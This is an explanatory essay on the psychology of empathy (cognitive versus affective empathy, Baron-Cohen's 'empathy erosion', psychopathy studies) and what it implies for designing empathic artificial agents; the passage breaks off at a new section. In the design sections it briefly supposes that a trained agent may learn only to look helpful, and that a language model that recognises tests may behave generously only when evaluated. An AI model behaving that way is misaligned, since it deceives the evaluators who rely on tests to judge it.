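# Can Empathy Be Engineered into Artificial Agents? What the Psychology of Empathy Says

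## What empathy is, and what building it would mean

Empathy is the everyday name for several capacities that let people know what others think and feel, share some of it, and care how others fare. The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the English word in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung* ("feeling into"), a term from the theory of art. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* entry traces two lines of research that later merged under the word. In the first, which concerns how people can know other minds, empathy is a kind of knowledge. In the second, which goes back to the philosophers David Hume and Adam Smith, empathy is an emotional tie that leads people to look after one another.

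The term "empathic machine" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean software that detects sadness in a voice, or an agent that gives up something of its own for someone else's sake. An engineer could fully achieve the first without getting any closer to the second.

### A colleague crying at a desk

Suppose a woman takes a phone call at work, hangs up and starts to cry. A man at the next desk notices.

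He may work out what has happened. She was waiting for news of her father and the call came from a hospital, so the news is probably bad and she may want to leave without explaining herself. Working out what another being thinks or feels is called cognitive empathy. He can do it by imagining himself in her position or by inferring from what he knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that the term may mislead, since many people expect empathy to involve knowing a feeling "from the inside", which inference doesn't require.

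Her grief may also make him sad, while he stays aware that the sadness is about her trouble and not his own. This is affective empathy, an emotional response that is prompted by another person's state and fits it. If instead his mood sinks and he thinks he is just having a bad afternoon, he has caught her emotion without recognising it as hers. Psychologists call this emotional contagion, and newborns who cry when they hear another newborn cry are probably showing an early form of it.

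Two further reactions look alike to an observer. In personal distress, the man finds the sobbing hard to bear and wants his own discomfort to end. He might put on headphones, go for coffee, or comfort her if that is the quickest way to stop the crying. In empathic concern, also called compassion or sympathy, he feels for her and wants things to go better for *her*, which putting on headphones would not achieve.

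These reactions mix in real life, and a mourner at a funeral can have all of them within an hour. But they come from different mechanisms and lead to different behaviour when the person can easily leave. They also do not have to occur in a fixed order. Daniel Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, distinguishes feeling *for* someone from feeling *as* that person feels. In his example, bystanders feel concern for an unconscious accident victim, who has no feelings for them to share.

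The primatologist Frans de Waal disagreed with Batson in the discussion that followed Batson's essay. For de Waal, empathy explains altruism well because the other's situation becomes partly one's own. Batson thinks concern arises when a person perceives a need and *already* values the welfare of whoever has it. If de Waal is right, an engineer might start with shared states and hope that concern grows out of them, but if Batson is right, the engineer also has to find some other way to make the agent value others' welfare.

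### Baron-Cohen's two parts

The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen defines empathy as identifying what someone else is thinking or feeling and responding with an appropriate emotion. In *Exchange with Simon Baron-Cohen* (Waldman, 2016), he calls these the "recognition element" and the "response element", and says that one without the other is not really empathy. Pity at another person's sadness is an appropriate response even though the two emotions differ, but pleasure at another person's pain is not.

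Neither part entails acting for the other person's good. People can use recognition for any purpose, and Batson points out that a skilled chess player or negotiator takes the opponent's perspective in order to win. The emotional response may not lead to action either. In *The Empathy Quotient*, Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright (2004) give the example of a pedestrian who passes a homeless person in winter without helping. If she feels pity but no wish to do anything, they count this as empathy without sympathy. If she wishes to help but decides that it would be futile, they still count it as sympathy.

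The definition leaves open whether the pedestrian values the other person's welfare for its own sake, as a reason to act. Batson calls a motive altruistic when its ultimate goal is to increase the other's welfare. Someone can satisfy both halves of Baron-Cohen's definition with very little of this motive, or with one too weak to persist when helping requires any sacrifice.

### Evidence from brain damage

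An engineer would benefit from knowing whether understanding and feeling are separate mechanisms in people. The best-known evidence that they are comes from *Two systems for empathy* (2009), in which Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry tested 30 neurological patients and 34 healthy volunteers. Eleven patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Eight had damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, a fold on the side of the frontal lobe that researchers have linked to imitation. The remaining eleven had damage elsewhere and served as a second comparison group. Head injury was the most common cause in each group, and tumours and strokes caused the rest.

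Everyone took three tests:

- A 28-item questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, on which people describe themselves. The researchers averaged its scales for perspective-taking and for imagining oneself into fiction to obtain a cognitive score. They averaged its scales for empathic concern and personal distress to obtain an emotional score.
- A set of 52 photographs of eyes. For each, the participant chose which of two words named the emotion.
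- Eight stories about false beliefs, which require the reader to keep track of what one character thinks another character thinks.

The ventromedial patients did worse than every other group on the cognitive scales and the false-belief stories, but their emotional scores and their reading of eyes did not differ reliably from those of the healthy volunteers. The patients with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus had the opposite profile, with low emotional scores, poor reading of eyes and normal results on the cognitive measures. This pattern, in which each kind of damage impairs the ability that the other spares, is called a double dissociation. It is evidence against the idea that people understand other people's feelings only by first catching them, because then the inferior frontal patients should have lost both abilities. The pattern held when the researchers adjusted separately for age,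 education, lesion size and depression.

However, the study does not establish that damage to the inferior frontal gyrus stops people caring about others. Its emotional score combines personal distress with empathic concern, which are different reactions, and only personal distress differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.04, against 0.08 for concern). The article's table of averages also contradicts its text by giving the inferior frontal patients the highest concern of any group. This may be a printing error, because the contradiction disappears if their figures are swapped with those of the patients with damage elsewhere.

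Researchers also disagree about whether some tests measure emotional or cognitive empathy, which makes a dissociation between the two systems less clear-cut. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues treat reading emotions from eyes as part of emotional empathy. Baron-Cohen's own group uses tests of emotion recognition, including one based on eyes, to measure *cognitive* empathy, according to the Autism Research Centre's *Empathy and autism* page.

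The groups were also small and uneven. Only five of the eleven ventromedial patients scored at least one standard deviation below average on cognitive empathy, and four of the eight inferior frontal patients did so on emotional empathy. The researchers acknowledge that each kind of damage seemed to lower both kinds of empathy somewhat, though the effect was not statistically significant, and that a double dissociation proves only that two processes *can* separate.

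Later work made the division between the two systems even less clear. *Are you upset?* (Tsuchida and Fellows, 2012) found that ventromedial damage impaired the ability to detect subtle facial expressions, which the 2009 patients had appeared to keep. *The Neural Bases for Empathy* (Shamay-Tsoory, 2012) still defended two systems but assigned each to a network of several regions.

*Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reviews other findings that do not fit a purely cognitive loss. Patients with ventromedial damage show weaker bodily arousal when they look at pictures of people in pain. In one experiment, participants overheard someone describe a personal tragedy and then played a bargaining game over money with that person. Healthy participants gave more money to a partner they believed was suffering, but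 the patients did not.

Scheffer and colleagues then asked whether such patients simply avoid empathising. They had 13 patients choose repeatedly between describing a refugee child's appearance and attending to the child's feelings. The patients chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for people with other brain damage and 37% for healthy participants, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The samples were small, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that willingness to empathise can also remain when other parts of empathy fail.

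Understanding and emotional response appear to be partly separable in people, so a designer cannot assume that a machine with one will have the other. The 2009 study did not measure helping, so it does not show how either ability affects the other person.

### What an engineer could aim at

In machine learning, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does given what it observes. While a learning agent trains, a reward function scores outcomes, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further to change its behaviour, for instance to make a chatbot more polite.

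The reward function shapes the policy, but the two can differ. An agent rewarded for helping may have learned to help, but it may equally have learned to look helpful, or to help only in situations that resemble its training.

The most modest target is a system that recognises how a person feels. It takes in a face, a voice or a message and estimates, for example, that a customer is upset or a driver is tired. This is the machine counterpart of cognitive empathy, and it is as useful for swindling people as for caring for them.

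A more ambitious design gives the system internal states that respond to someone else's. For example, a robot might have a variable that falls whenever it detects that its partner is in trouble, and that changes how the robot behaves. This resembles concern if the variable recovers only when the partner does, because the robot then has a standing reason to help. If the robot can restore the variable by turning its camera away, the state resembles personal distress instead.

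The remaining target is an objective that includes the other's welfare. In its simplest form the agent maximises

*U = own payoff + w × other's welfare*

where *w* is the other-regarding weight, a number saying how much another's welfare counts (some papers write it λ). Suppose that helping costs the agent 2 units and benefits the other by 5. The agent helps if 5*w* is greater than 2, that is, if *w* exceeds 0.4. At *w* = 0 it never pays a cost for anyone, however accurately it reads their feelings. This design needs no imitation of emotion, which fits a possibility that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises about people: a detached recognition that someone is suffering might be enough for sympathy. It does need a good measure of welfare. An agent that counts smiles as welfare has a reason to produce smiles.

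None of these designs settles whether the system feels anything. In people, affective empathy includes an experience. An engineer can show that a machine has an internal state with a similar role, one that responds to another's trouble and steers behaviour, without knowing whether the machine experiences anything. Some researchers hold that real empathy requires a body that can be harmed. Whether a system feels is a separate question from what it will do for others, and evidence about one should not be treated as evidence about the other.

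### The test

Patients, experimental volunteers, simulated agents and language models differ so much that only a question about behaviour applies to all of them. That question is whether another's welfare changes the agent's choice when helping requires a sacrifice, when nobody is watching, and when nobody has told the agent to help.

Each condition rules out a simpler explanation for helping. Help that requires no sacrifice could come from almost any motive, including a very slight preference for being kind. An agent with an audience may help to protect its reputation, and a trained system may also do so for reward. If the agent is told to help, the test measures obedience. The bargaining game that Scheffer and colleagues describe comes close to meeting the conditions, since generosity cost the players money, but a partner received the offer and could respond.

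Testing whether someone acts for "another's welfare" also requires a comparison. Suppose the man in the office stays even though he will miss his last train, everyone else has gone home, and nobody has asked him to stay. An experimenter could repeat the evening with the woman perfectly content, her eyes streaming only from hay fever. If he stays then too, her distress was not what kept him there. To test for personal distress, the experimenter could repeat the original evening but let him leave early and easily, by a door that takes him out of earshot.

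In tests of artificial agents, the condition that "nobody is watching" is hard to meet. Developers can record everything a system does, so the condition has to mean that the system has no cue that someone will see or score its choice. A language model that has learned to recognise tests may help generously in every one of them. Even helping without such cues is limited evidence that an agent values the other person, because a fixed habit of helping can produce the same choices until the situation changes enough that the habit no longer helps. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to vary what the agent gives up by helping, the other person's need and the form the help takes, and see whether the agent's choices follow that person's welfare.

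## Baron-Cohen's explanation of cruelty as a loss of empathy

An agent that values other minds should help people and also refuse to hurt them. In *Zero Degrees of Empathy* (2011), published in the United States as *The Science of Evil*, Simon Baron-Cohen argues that a loss of empathy best explains human cruelty. If he is right, an engineer who wants a machine that won't mistreat anyone should build empathy into it and keep that empathy from failing.

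### From "evil" to empathy erosion

In *the science of empathy*, a book extract, Baron-Cohen (2011) recalls a physiology lecture at a London medical school. The lecturer told students that the best data on how people adapt to extreme cold came from Dachau, where Nazi scientists had put prisoners into vats of freezing water and recorded their heart rates. Baron-Cohen wanted to know how anyone could do this to another human being.

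Baron-Cohen proposes to talk about "empathy erosion" instead of evil. He thinks the usual answer, that the scientists were evil, explains nothing. As *Science News*' *BOOK REVIEW* points out, definitions of evil are circular, since the evidence that someone is evil is that they do evil things.

Baron-Cohen argues that cruelty requires treating a person as an object. The Dachau scientists used prisoners as equipment for producing a graph. Charlotte Moore's review of the book in the *Spectator* mentions another example, in which people cut off a living person's finger to steal a ring. Ordinary sympathy would stop most people from doing either, so Baron-Cohen concludes that empathy has switched off in those who do.

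Bitter resentment, blind hatred, and the desire to take revenge or protect someone can temporarily suppress empathy. Alcohol, fatigue and depression can also reduce it. In some people, low empathy is lasting. In *The Science of Evil*, an article that summarises the book, Baron-Cohen (2011) places everyone on a scale from zero to six degrees of empathy. People's positions form a bell curve, with most near the middle and few at either end.

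Baron-Cohen attributes each person's level of empathy to an "empathy circuit" in the brain. According to *Times Higher Education*'s review *Zero Degrees of Empathy* (2011), the circuit has at least ten connected regions, and empathy varies by degrees with its activity. Stress may temporarily reduce that activity, and neglect or genes may prevent the circuit from developing, but Baron-Cohen holds that the same circuit is involved in every case.

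Baron-Cohen writes that cruel acts always entail zero degrees of empathy, but that people at zero degrees need not be cruel. Even one torturer who felt for his victims would therefore count against the theory, while harmless people without empathy would not.

### Zero-negative and zero-positive

Baron-Cohen calls people "zero-negative" if their lack of empathy, in his view, does no good to them or anyone around them. The group consists of psychopaths, narcissists (who are preoccupied with their own importance) and people with borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods and relationships and a strong fear of abandonment.

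Baron-Cohen's example of borderline personality disorder is Carol, aged 39. When her children disobey her, she screams that she hates them and is going to kill herself. Minutes later she drives to a friend's house and has a pleasant evening. Baron-Cohen thinks her own feelings are so strong that she has no room to consider what her children feel. His example of a psychopath is Paul, aged 28, whose formal diagnosis is antisocial personality disorder. He is in a secure prison for murder. He killed a man in a bar with a broken bottle because he thought the man had stared at him. When asked whether he was sorry, he replied that nobody had ever been sorry for how they had treated him.

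Baron-Cohen calls autistic people "zero-positive". He thinks they struggle with empathy because their minds are unusually well tuned to finding rules and patterns, which he calls systemizing. This helps them with machines or mathematics but hinders them with emotions, which follow few rules. *Om ondskap*, a review in the Norwegian psychology journal *Psykologtidsskriftet*, quotes his example of a bell-ringer called Michael. When a colleague said he had to go to a friend's funeral, Michael, meaning no harm, answered "Okay" and asked what time he would be back. Baron-Cohen says that autistic people are no more likely than others to be cruel, and that many reason their way to a strict moral code.

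Many of the people he describes reject these labels. Diane Engster, a long-standing advocate for people with mental illness, wrote in Rutsch's *Live Text Chat here with Professor Simon Baron-Cohen* (July 2011) that she knew many people with borderline personality disorder and that none lacked empathy. Baron-Cohen replied that he wanted to draw attention to the help they might need. In an interview with the website Science 2.0, he also conceded that autistic people who score below average on a test of empathy do not necessarily have *zero* empathy, and that the evidence for an emotional deficit in autism is inconsistent.

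The types also fit badly on a single scale. The book extract describes someone at zero degrees as having no idea how others will feel or react. But Baron-Cohen says that psychopaths have normal cognitive empathy and lack only affective empathy. A swindler who knows how his victim will react doesn't fit the extract's description of zero. A person's position on the scale from zero to six doesn't show which of the two abilities they lack.

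### Genes, parents and circumstances

Baron-Cohen argues that genes and upbringing both contribute to a loss of empathy. Carol's mother ignored her as a baby for fear of spoiling her, hit her when she disobeyed and sent her to boarding school at eight. Baron-Cohen told Rutsch's session that about 80% of people with borderline personality disorder suffered emotional neglect and abuse in childhood. He builds on the work of the psychiatrist John Bowlby, who studied how parental care affects a child's later emotional life, and compares early affection to an "internal pot of gold" that a child can draw on as an adult.

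The book also cites brain research showing that people with borderline personality disorder have less activity in parts of the frontal and temporal lobes that Baron-Cohen assigns to the empathy circuit. People who were abused as children also tend to have a smaller amygdala. These findings are consistent with his theory, but they don't show that reduced empathy makes anyone cruel. The amygdala responds to threat, so early abuse might instead leave a person quick to feel attacked, which would explain Carol's and Paul's outbursts just as well.

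Baron-Cohen is optimistic that lost empathy can return. The extract ends with two fathers, one Palestinian and one Israeli, who had each lost a son in the conflict. They met when the Israeli father rang a stranger in Gaza through a charity that offered free telephone calls between bereaved families on the two sides. Both men wept. The case is moving, but both men had volunteered to talk, and neither had killed anyone.

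### The Empathy Quotient

Baron-Cohen and Sally Wheelwright designed the Empathy Quotient (EQ) to measure where a person falls on the scale. It has 60 first-person statements, which the respondent rates on a four-point range from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Twenty of the statements are filler, and the other 40 earn 0, 1 or 2 points each, so totals run from 0 to 80.

The EQ is useful for comparing groups, and people tend to get similar scores when they take it twice. On average, women score higher than men, humanities students higher than science students, and autistic people lower than the general population. But Baron-Cohen told Rutsch's session that such comparisons "say nothing about individuals", because the groups overlap.

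A single total also combines answers about cognitive empathy, emotional reactions and social skills, so two people can get the same score for different reasons. Someone who reads others well but feels little could score 40, as could someone who is easily moved but often misreads people. The total cannot show whether a person would give anything up for someone else's sake.

The larger problem is that respondents rate themselves. Baron-Cohen told Science 2.0 that self-report of empathy is "highly unreliable" and that a parent, a teacher or an independent observer should corroborate the score. He compared people low in empathy to colour-blind people, who may assume they see the same colours as everyone else until an optician tests them. Other research supports his caution, since self-rated empathy correlates only weakly with performance on tests of understanding other people. A developer who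 asks a chatbot how much it cares about its users is also relying on self-report, and has even less reason to trust the answer.

### A cause or a new name?

"Empathy erosion" could turn out to be as circular an explanation as "evil". If the only evidence that a man's empathy has switched off is that he treated someone as an object, then saying it switched off doesn't explain why he did so.

In discussing criminal responsibility, Baron-Cohen compares a violent person with an underactive empathy circuit to a person with diabetes, whose thirst comes from a problem with insulin. (He told Science 2.0 that neurology is not a "get out of jail free" card and that offenders should still face consequences, such as detention in a secure setting.) The insulin explanation works because a doctor can measure insulin without knowing whether the patient is thirsty, and can reduce the thirst by correcting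 the insulin. To explain cruelty in the same way, a researcher would have to measure a person's empathy independently of the cruel act, show that it was low beforehand, and show that raising it makes cruelty less likely.

The brain scans are a step in that direction, but they compare people with different diagnoses or childhoods, and nobody can scan a person's brain during a massacre. Baron-Cohen infers the loss of empathy in individual atrocities from the act itself.

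Baron-Cohen's requirement that the emotional response be *appropriate* raises another difficulty. The reviewer for *Times Higher Education* asked whether the person in distress, the person responding or a third party decides what is appropriate. People who agree about what a freedom fighter did may still disagree about whether it showed a lack of empathy. The new term therefore carries a moral judgement, much as the old one did, and an engineer could not write it into a reward function without deciding whose judgement counts.

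### Beliefs and orders

Much of the worst cruelty in history was organised, and many of the people who carried it out were psychologically ordinary. Matthew Taylor, who chaired Baron-Cohen's lecture at the RSA, a London society that promotes social reform, raised this objection in the society's *in deepest empathy* (2011). He saw no reason to believe that Germans in the 1930s or Rwandan Hutus in 1994 acted as they did because of their genes or individual upbringing. He added that individual factors also cannot explain why hostility to gay people fell suddenly in the 1980s and 1990s.

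Baron-Cohen can reply that hatred temporarily erodes empathy in people whose usual level is normal. He makes a similar point about terrorism in a passage that *Psykologtidsskriftet* quotes. A terrorist may choose a target because of a belief, such as that someone is threatening his people's freedom, so the act does not necessarily result from an empathy deficit. But Baron-Cohen writes that "one has to recognize" that the terrorist's empathy is off at the moment of the act.

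This reply weakens the explanation considerably. If the belief drives the attack, the loss of empathy is at most an intermediate step, and it may come only after the terrorist has decided that his victims deserve to die. Rune Flaaten Bjørk, who wrote the Norwegian review after the terrorist attacks of 22 July 2011 in Oslo and on the island of Utøya, complained that the book discusses political and social causes too little to explain why people lose empathy. Some killers may also act out of empathy for victims on their own side, which is part of the psychologist Paul Bloom's case against relying on empathy.

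Obedience is a harder case for the theory. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give a man what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Many sweated, trembled and protested, but carried on. Some of their distress may have been about their own predicament, but if even a few felt for the man while they hurt him, then a person can be cruel without reaching zero degrees of empathy. Baron-Cohen's definition of empathy requires only an appropriate emotion. He could reply that real empathy would have made them stop, but that would add a requirement to act and make the theory true by definition.

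### Do less empathic people behave more aggressively?

Researchers can at least test whether people with less empathy are more aggressive. *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (Vachon, Lynam and Johnson, 2014) combined 106 results from published and unpublished studies of adults, including students, members of the public and criminals. The overall correlation was −0.11, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 means that aggression falls in exact step as empathy rises. It was −0.20 for verbal aggression, −0.12 for physical aggression and −0.09 for sexual aggression.

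A correlation of −0.11 means that differences in empathy account for about 1% of the variation in aggression (0.11 squared is 0.012). If both traits follow a bell curve, about 53 or 54 of every 100 people with below-average empathy are above average in aggression, compared with 50 if the traits were unrelated.

Vachon, Lynam and Johnson found the result surprising because clinicians use empathy training to treat aggressive people, and deficient empathy is a criterion for most psychological disorders that involve aggression. They also acknowledged that the field relies on a few self-report questionnaires and called for different ways of measuring empathy.

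Their result is compatible with Baron-Cohen's central claim, which is about a person's state at the moment of a cruel act. If everyone lost their empathy for a few minutes each month and all violence happened in those minutes, Baron-Cohen would be right, yet a questionnaire about how people usually feel would barely predict violence. One participant in Rutsch's session similarly noted that people may answer such questionnaires in quiet moments but show much less empathy under the demands of daily life.

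The weak correlation does more damage to the theory's claim about lasting differences between people. If cruelty is concentrated at the low end of the empathy bell curve, low scorers should be noticeably more aggressive. Harmless people with low empathy would weaken the correlation, but then empathy is a poor guide to who will be cruel, and whatever separates Paul from Michael the bell-ringer matters more.

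Ordinary random error in the questionnaires could make the correlation look weaker than it is, but not by much. Statisticians correct for this error by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If both reliabilities were 0.7, the corrected correlation would still be only about −0.16. For the true correlation to be −0.5, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.22, which would make the questionnaires close to useless.

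Systematic error is more plausible. If the least empathic people don't know how little empathy they have, as Baron-Cohen suggests, they will overrate themselves and the relation will look weaker than it is. However, the same error would affect evidence he uses himself. When he told Rutsch's session that empathy follows a bell curve in the general population, his example was the distribution of scores on the EQ, which is also a self-report questionnaire.

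Later work has not found a much stronger relation. *Predicting youth aggression with empathy and callous unemotional traits* (Ritchie, Neufeld and colleagues, 2022) combined 192 results from children and adolescents. Correlations between empathy and aggression ranged from −0.06 to −0.26, depending on the type of empathy and the type of aggression. Callous-unemotional traits, a broader pattern that includes shallow emotion and a lack of guilt, correlated with aggression at 0.30 to 0.37. Something about a person's emotional make-up does seem to matter, even if the usual empathy scales capture only part of it.

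The link between empathy and aggression also depends on the type of each. *The relation between empathy and offending*, by Van Langen, Wissink and colleagues, compared offenders with non-offenders across 38 studies and 6,631 participants. Offenders scored 0.43 standard deviations lower on cognitive empathy and 0.19 lower on affective empathy. Baron-Cohen's account of psychopaths, who understand feelings without responding to them, would suggest a larger gap in affective empathy. But not all offenders are cruel, and the size of the gap depended partly on the test.

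*Distinct profiles of reactive and proactive aggression in adolescents* separates proactive aggression, which a person uses to get something, from reactive aggression, which is a response to provocation. Adolescents who used proactive aggression had lower empathy, but reactive aggression was not significantly related to empathy. The second result fits poorly with Baron-Cohen's examples, because Carol and Paul both lash out when they believe someone has disrespected them, which is closer to reactive aggression.

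Vachon and Lynam responded to the weak correlation by designing a new questionnaire, described in *Development and Validation of the Affective and Cognitive Measure of Empathy*. They thought existing scales could detect indifference but not enjoyment of another's suffering or contempt for it, so they added a separate scale for those reactions. Baron-Cohen's zero degrees covers both indifferent people and people who enjoy suffering, since neither group responds with an appropriate emotion, but someone who doesn't notice a stranger's pain is much less dangerous than someone who seeks it out.

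### Consequences for design

If Baron-Cohen is right that people are cruel only when their empathy is switched off, the priority is to make sure an agent's regard for people never switches off. Human empathy fails under anger, stress and hatred. The comparable pressures on an artificial agent would be a strongly rewarded goal, an order from its operator or an insult from a user, so developers should test agents under those pressures as well as in ordinary conversation.

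Keeping the agent's regard for others above zero would not always prevent it from harming them, though. Suppose a harmful act would gain the agent 10 units of welfare and the other person would lose 5. If the agent gives the other person's welfare the weight *w* relative to its own, it refrains only if 5*w* is greater than 10, that is, if *w* exceeds 2. An agent that gives the other's welfare the same weight as its own (*w* = 1) would go ahead. An ideological killer may reason the same way if he regrets the deaths but thinks the cause matters more.

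A firm rule against harming people would stop the agent from doing so at any value of *w*. This is consistent with Baron-Cohen's view, since he told Rutsch's session that values such as treating others fairly can come from a code of practice instead of empathy. An engineer might therefore prevent much cruelty without building anything like an emotional response, but a rule covers only the harms its author thought of and gives the agent no reason to help anyone.

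If the weak correlation is also accurate, making an agent more empathic will not by itself make it much safer. Developers would have to give at least as much attention to its goals, its assumptions about the people it deals with and its responses to provocation. But the human figures may understate the effect empathy would have on a machine. Most people in these studies had some empathy, and were also restrained by conscience, reputation and fear of prison. A machine may start with none of these, so preventing it from doing harm would depend more on its regard for others.

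The new questionnaire's distinction between indifference and enjoyment also applies to machines. An agent with *w* = 0 harms people only when harm is useful to it, so removing the incentive is enough to stop it. If *w* is negative, the agent gains from another's loss and will give up some of its own payoff to cause it. A developer could accidentally produce such an agent, for example by rewarding it for maximizing its margin of victory over an opponent.

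## Psychopathy: understanding feelings without being moved by them

Baron-Cohen puts psychopaths in his "zero-negative" group and argues that they have normal cognitive empathy but lack affective empathy. If he is right, psychopathy is the closest human equivalent of a machine that predicts people accurately and gives their welfare no weight. The evidence supports only part of his account. People with psychopathy can usually work out what others think and feel when asked to, but they seem to do it less without prompting. Researchers also disagree about how large the emotional deficit in psychopathy is, and whether there is one at all.

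### Diagnosis

Clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained interviewer asks about the person's schooling, family, work and crimes, then scores each of 20 items from 0 to 2. The items cover superficial charm, shallow emotion, lack of remorse, impulsiveness and criminal behaviour. The usual threshold is 30 out of 40, though some researchers use 25. In *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, Chang, Tillem and colleagues (2021) estimate that 15–25% of adult prisoners meet the criteria for psychopathy, compared with about 1% of the general population.

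Antisocial personality disorder is a different and much more common diagnosis than psychopathy. It depends mainly on a history of aggression and rule-breaking, and between half and two-thirds of male prisoners meet the criteria. Paul, the murderer in Baron-Cohen's book, had this diagnosis. Chang and colleagues treat people who have only antisocial personality disorder as a separate group, impulsive and quick to react but without the charm and callousness of psychopathy. A violent offender is therefore not necessarily someone who understands feelings without sharing them.

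One of the 20 items on the checklist is "callous/lack of empathy", so psychopaths lack empathy partly by definition. But that item contributes at most 2 of the checklist's 40 points, so someone could score 0 on it and still reach 38, well above the threshold. Researchers therefore have to measure empathy separately to find out whether people with the diagnosis have less of it.

### Blair's account of distress and aggression

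In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair proposed an explanation of how empathy normally restrains violence. He started from observations of animals. When a dog that is losing a fight exposes its throat, the other dog usually stops attacking. Blair suggested that people have a similar mechanism, triggered by a sad or frightened face or the sound of crying. The aggressor feels an unpleasant jolt and tends to stop.

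Children also learn not to hurt others through this mechanism. A child who hits another child sees tears and feels the jolt. After this happens several times, the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant, and the child holds back before anyone cries. In Blair's view, people who develop psychopathy respond weakly to other people's distress from early in life. They can see that the other child is crying, but the crying doesn't make them want to stop, so they never learn to dislike the idea of hurting someone.

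Some findings fit this account. In *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, Shane and Groat (2018) list studies in which people with psychopathy had trouble identifying negative expressions or had weaker bodily reactions to another person's distress, but they acknowledge that other studies found no such difference. According to *Thinking about Others’ Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems, children who also have callous traits may attack even when the victim is visibly upset, especially if they stand to gain from it.

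A study that followed children into adulthood fits less well with Blair's view that the danger comes from a missing response to distress. As Chang and colleagues describe it, the amount of concern that toddlers showed for others between 14 and 36 months did not predict antisocial personality disorder at age 23. However, toddlers who reacted to another's distress with anger or hostility were more likely to have the disorder and the emotional traits of psychopathy later. Chang and colleagues regard the evidence as very preliminary, since few researchers have followed children for long enough.

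If Blair is right, the restraint depends on the aggressor perceiving distress, at least while he is learning. It also has to work automatically, because someone in the middle of an attack will not pause to consider how the victim feels. So it matters less whether a person *can* respond to distress than whether he does so unprompted.

### Meffert's experiment with films of hands

Harma Meffert, Valeria Gazzola, Christian Keysers and colleagues tested this difference in 2013 by comparing 18 male offenders with psychopathy to 26 controls. Such studies are rare because few prisons have brain scanners and few governments will pay to move dangerous prisoners to one. According to Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013), the Dutch justice system agreed to transport the offenders to a laboratory in Groningen.

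The experiment had three stages:

- Participants lay in the scanner and watched short films of two people's hands. One hand touched the other in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The researchers asked participants to watch as they would watch a favourite film.
- Participants watched the same films again. This time the researchers told them to empathise with one of the actors and try to feel what that person was feeling.
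- The researchers touched the participants' own hands in similar ways, including slapping them, while the scanner recorded their brain activity.

In the last stage, the team identified which brain regions were active when each participant was touched himself, so that they could check how strongly the same regions responded when he only saw someone else being touched. These regions included the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, and the insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain that is active during pain and disgust. Many neuroscientists interpret this overlap as a sign that the observer partly shares the other person's experience, and people who show less overlap tend to report less empathy.

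During the first viewing, the offenders' brains responded less than the controls'. After the instruction to empathise, the difference between the groups shrank markedly, and Gazzola said it "almost entirely disappeared". She concluded that psychopathy may involve "a reduced propensity to empathize, paired with a preserved capacity".

A capacity is what someone can do under suitable conditions, and a disposition (Gazzola's "propensity") is what someone tends to do without special prompting. A man who is fluent in French but answers every French letter in English has the capacity to reply in French without the disposition. This distinction may explain a finding that Chang and colleagues report about children with callous traits. On questionnaires, parents and teachers report clear problems with the children's cognitive empathy, while the children report few or none. The children may know the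 right answer when they fill in a questionnaire, but parents and teachers see how they usually behave.

According to Yandell's *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize*, Keysers said that psychopathic criminals have a switch for empathy and that "by default, it seems to be off". His claim goes beyond the experiment, in which the researchers gave the instruction that turned empathy on. The study did not test whether psychopathic offenders turn it on for their own purposes, such as charming a victim, and the team acknowledged that this was still unknown.

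The experiment has other limits. The instructed viewing always came second, so some of the change could have come from seeing the films again. The groups were small, which makes it easy to miss a difference that persists. The scans also measured neither concern nor helping. A man might vividly imagine the pain of a slap and not mind that someone else is feeling it. Researchers also disagree about which kind of empathy the study measured. Meffert's team was looking for shared experience, which is closer to affective empathy, but Chang and colleagues count the same results as evidence about cognitive empathy.

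Shane and Groat tried to remove some of this ambiguity by asking people to strengthen their own emotions instead of sharing someone else's. They scanned 67 people on probation or parole in the Albuquerque area, 15 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. The participants saw unpleasant pictures, including ones of snakes, dead bodies and people crying. Before each picture, the researchers instructed them to watch naturally or to increase or decrease whatever emotion it evoked.

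When the high scorers watched the pictures naturally, their brains responded less than those of the other groups. When they tried to increase their emotion, no region responded less than in the other groups, and their response was about as strong as the other groups' when merely watching. So the high scorers apparently needed an instruction and some effort to reach a level that other offenders reached without either. However, their ratings of how strongly they felt did not differ reliably from other people's in any condition, and the pictures tested negative emotion in general, not feeling for another person.

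A larger study found that instructions do not always help. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (Decety and colleagues, 2013), 121 male prisoners looked at pictures of bodily injuries and imagined that the injury was either their own or someone else's. The 37 men with high psychopathy scores had a typical brain response when they imagined being hurt themselves, but an atypical one when they imagined another person being hurt. When imagining another person's injury, men with more of the emotional and interpersonal traits of psychopathy had less activity in the amygdala and insula.

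The two tasks differed, which may explain the conflicting results. Meffert's team told people to feel what an actor in a film was feeling. Someone can do that by imagining the slap on his own hand, and Decety's prisoners also responded normally when they imagined pain happening to themselves. If this explanation is correct, psychopathic offenders can still imagine themselves in a painful situation, but this does not amount to feeling for the other person.

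### Drayton's experiment with dots

The experiments so far concern emotional responses. In *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) asked a similar question about cognitive empathy. Earlier studies had mostly found cognitive empathy intact, but participants in those studies had been told to think about someone else's mind. Drayton and colleagues tested what happens when the other person is irrelevant to the task.

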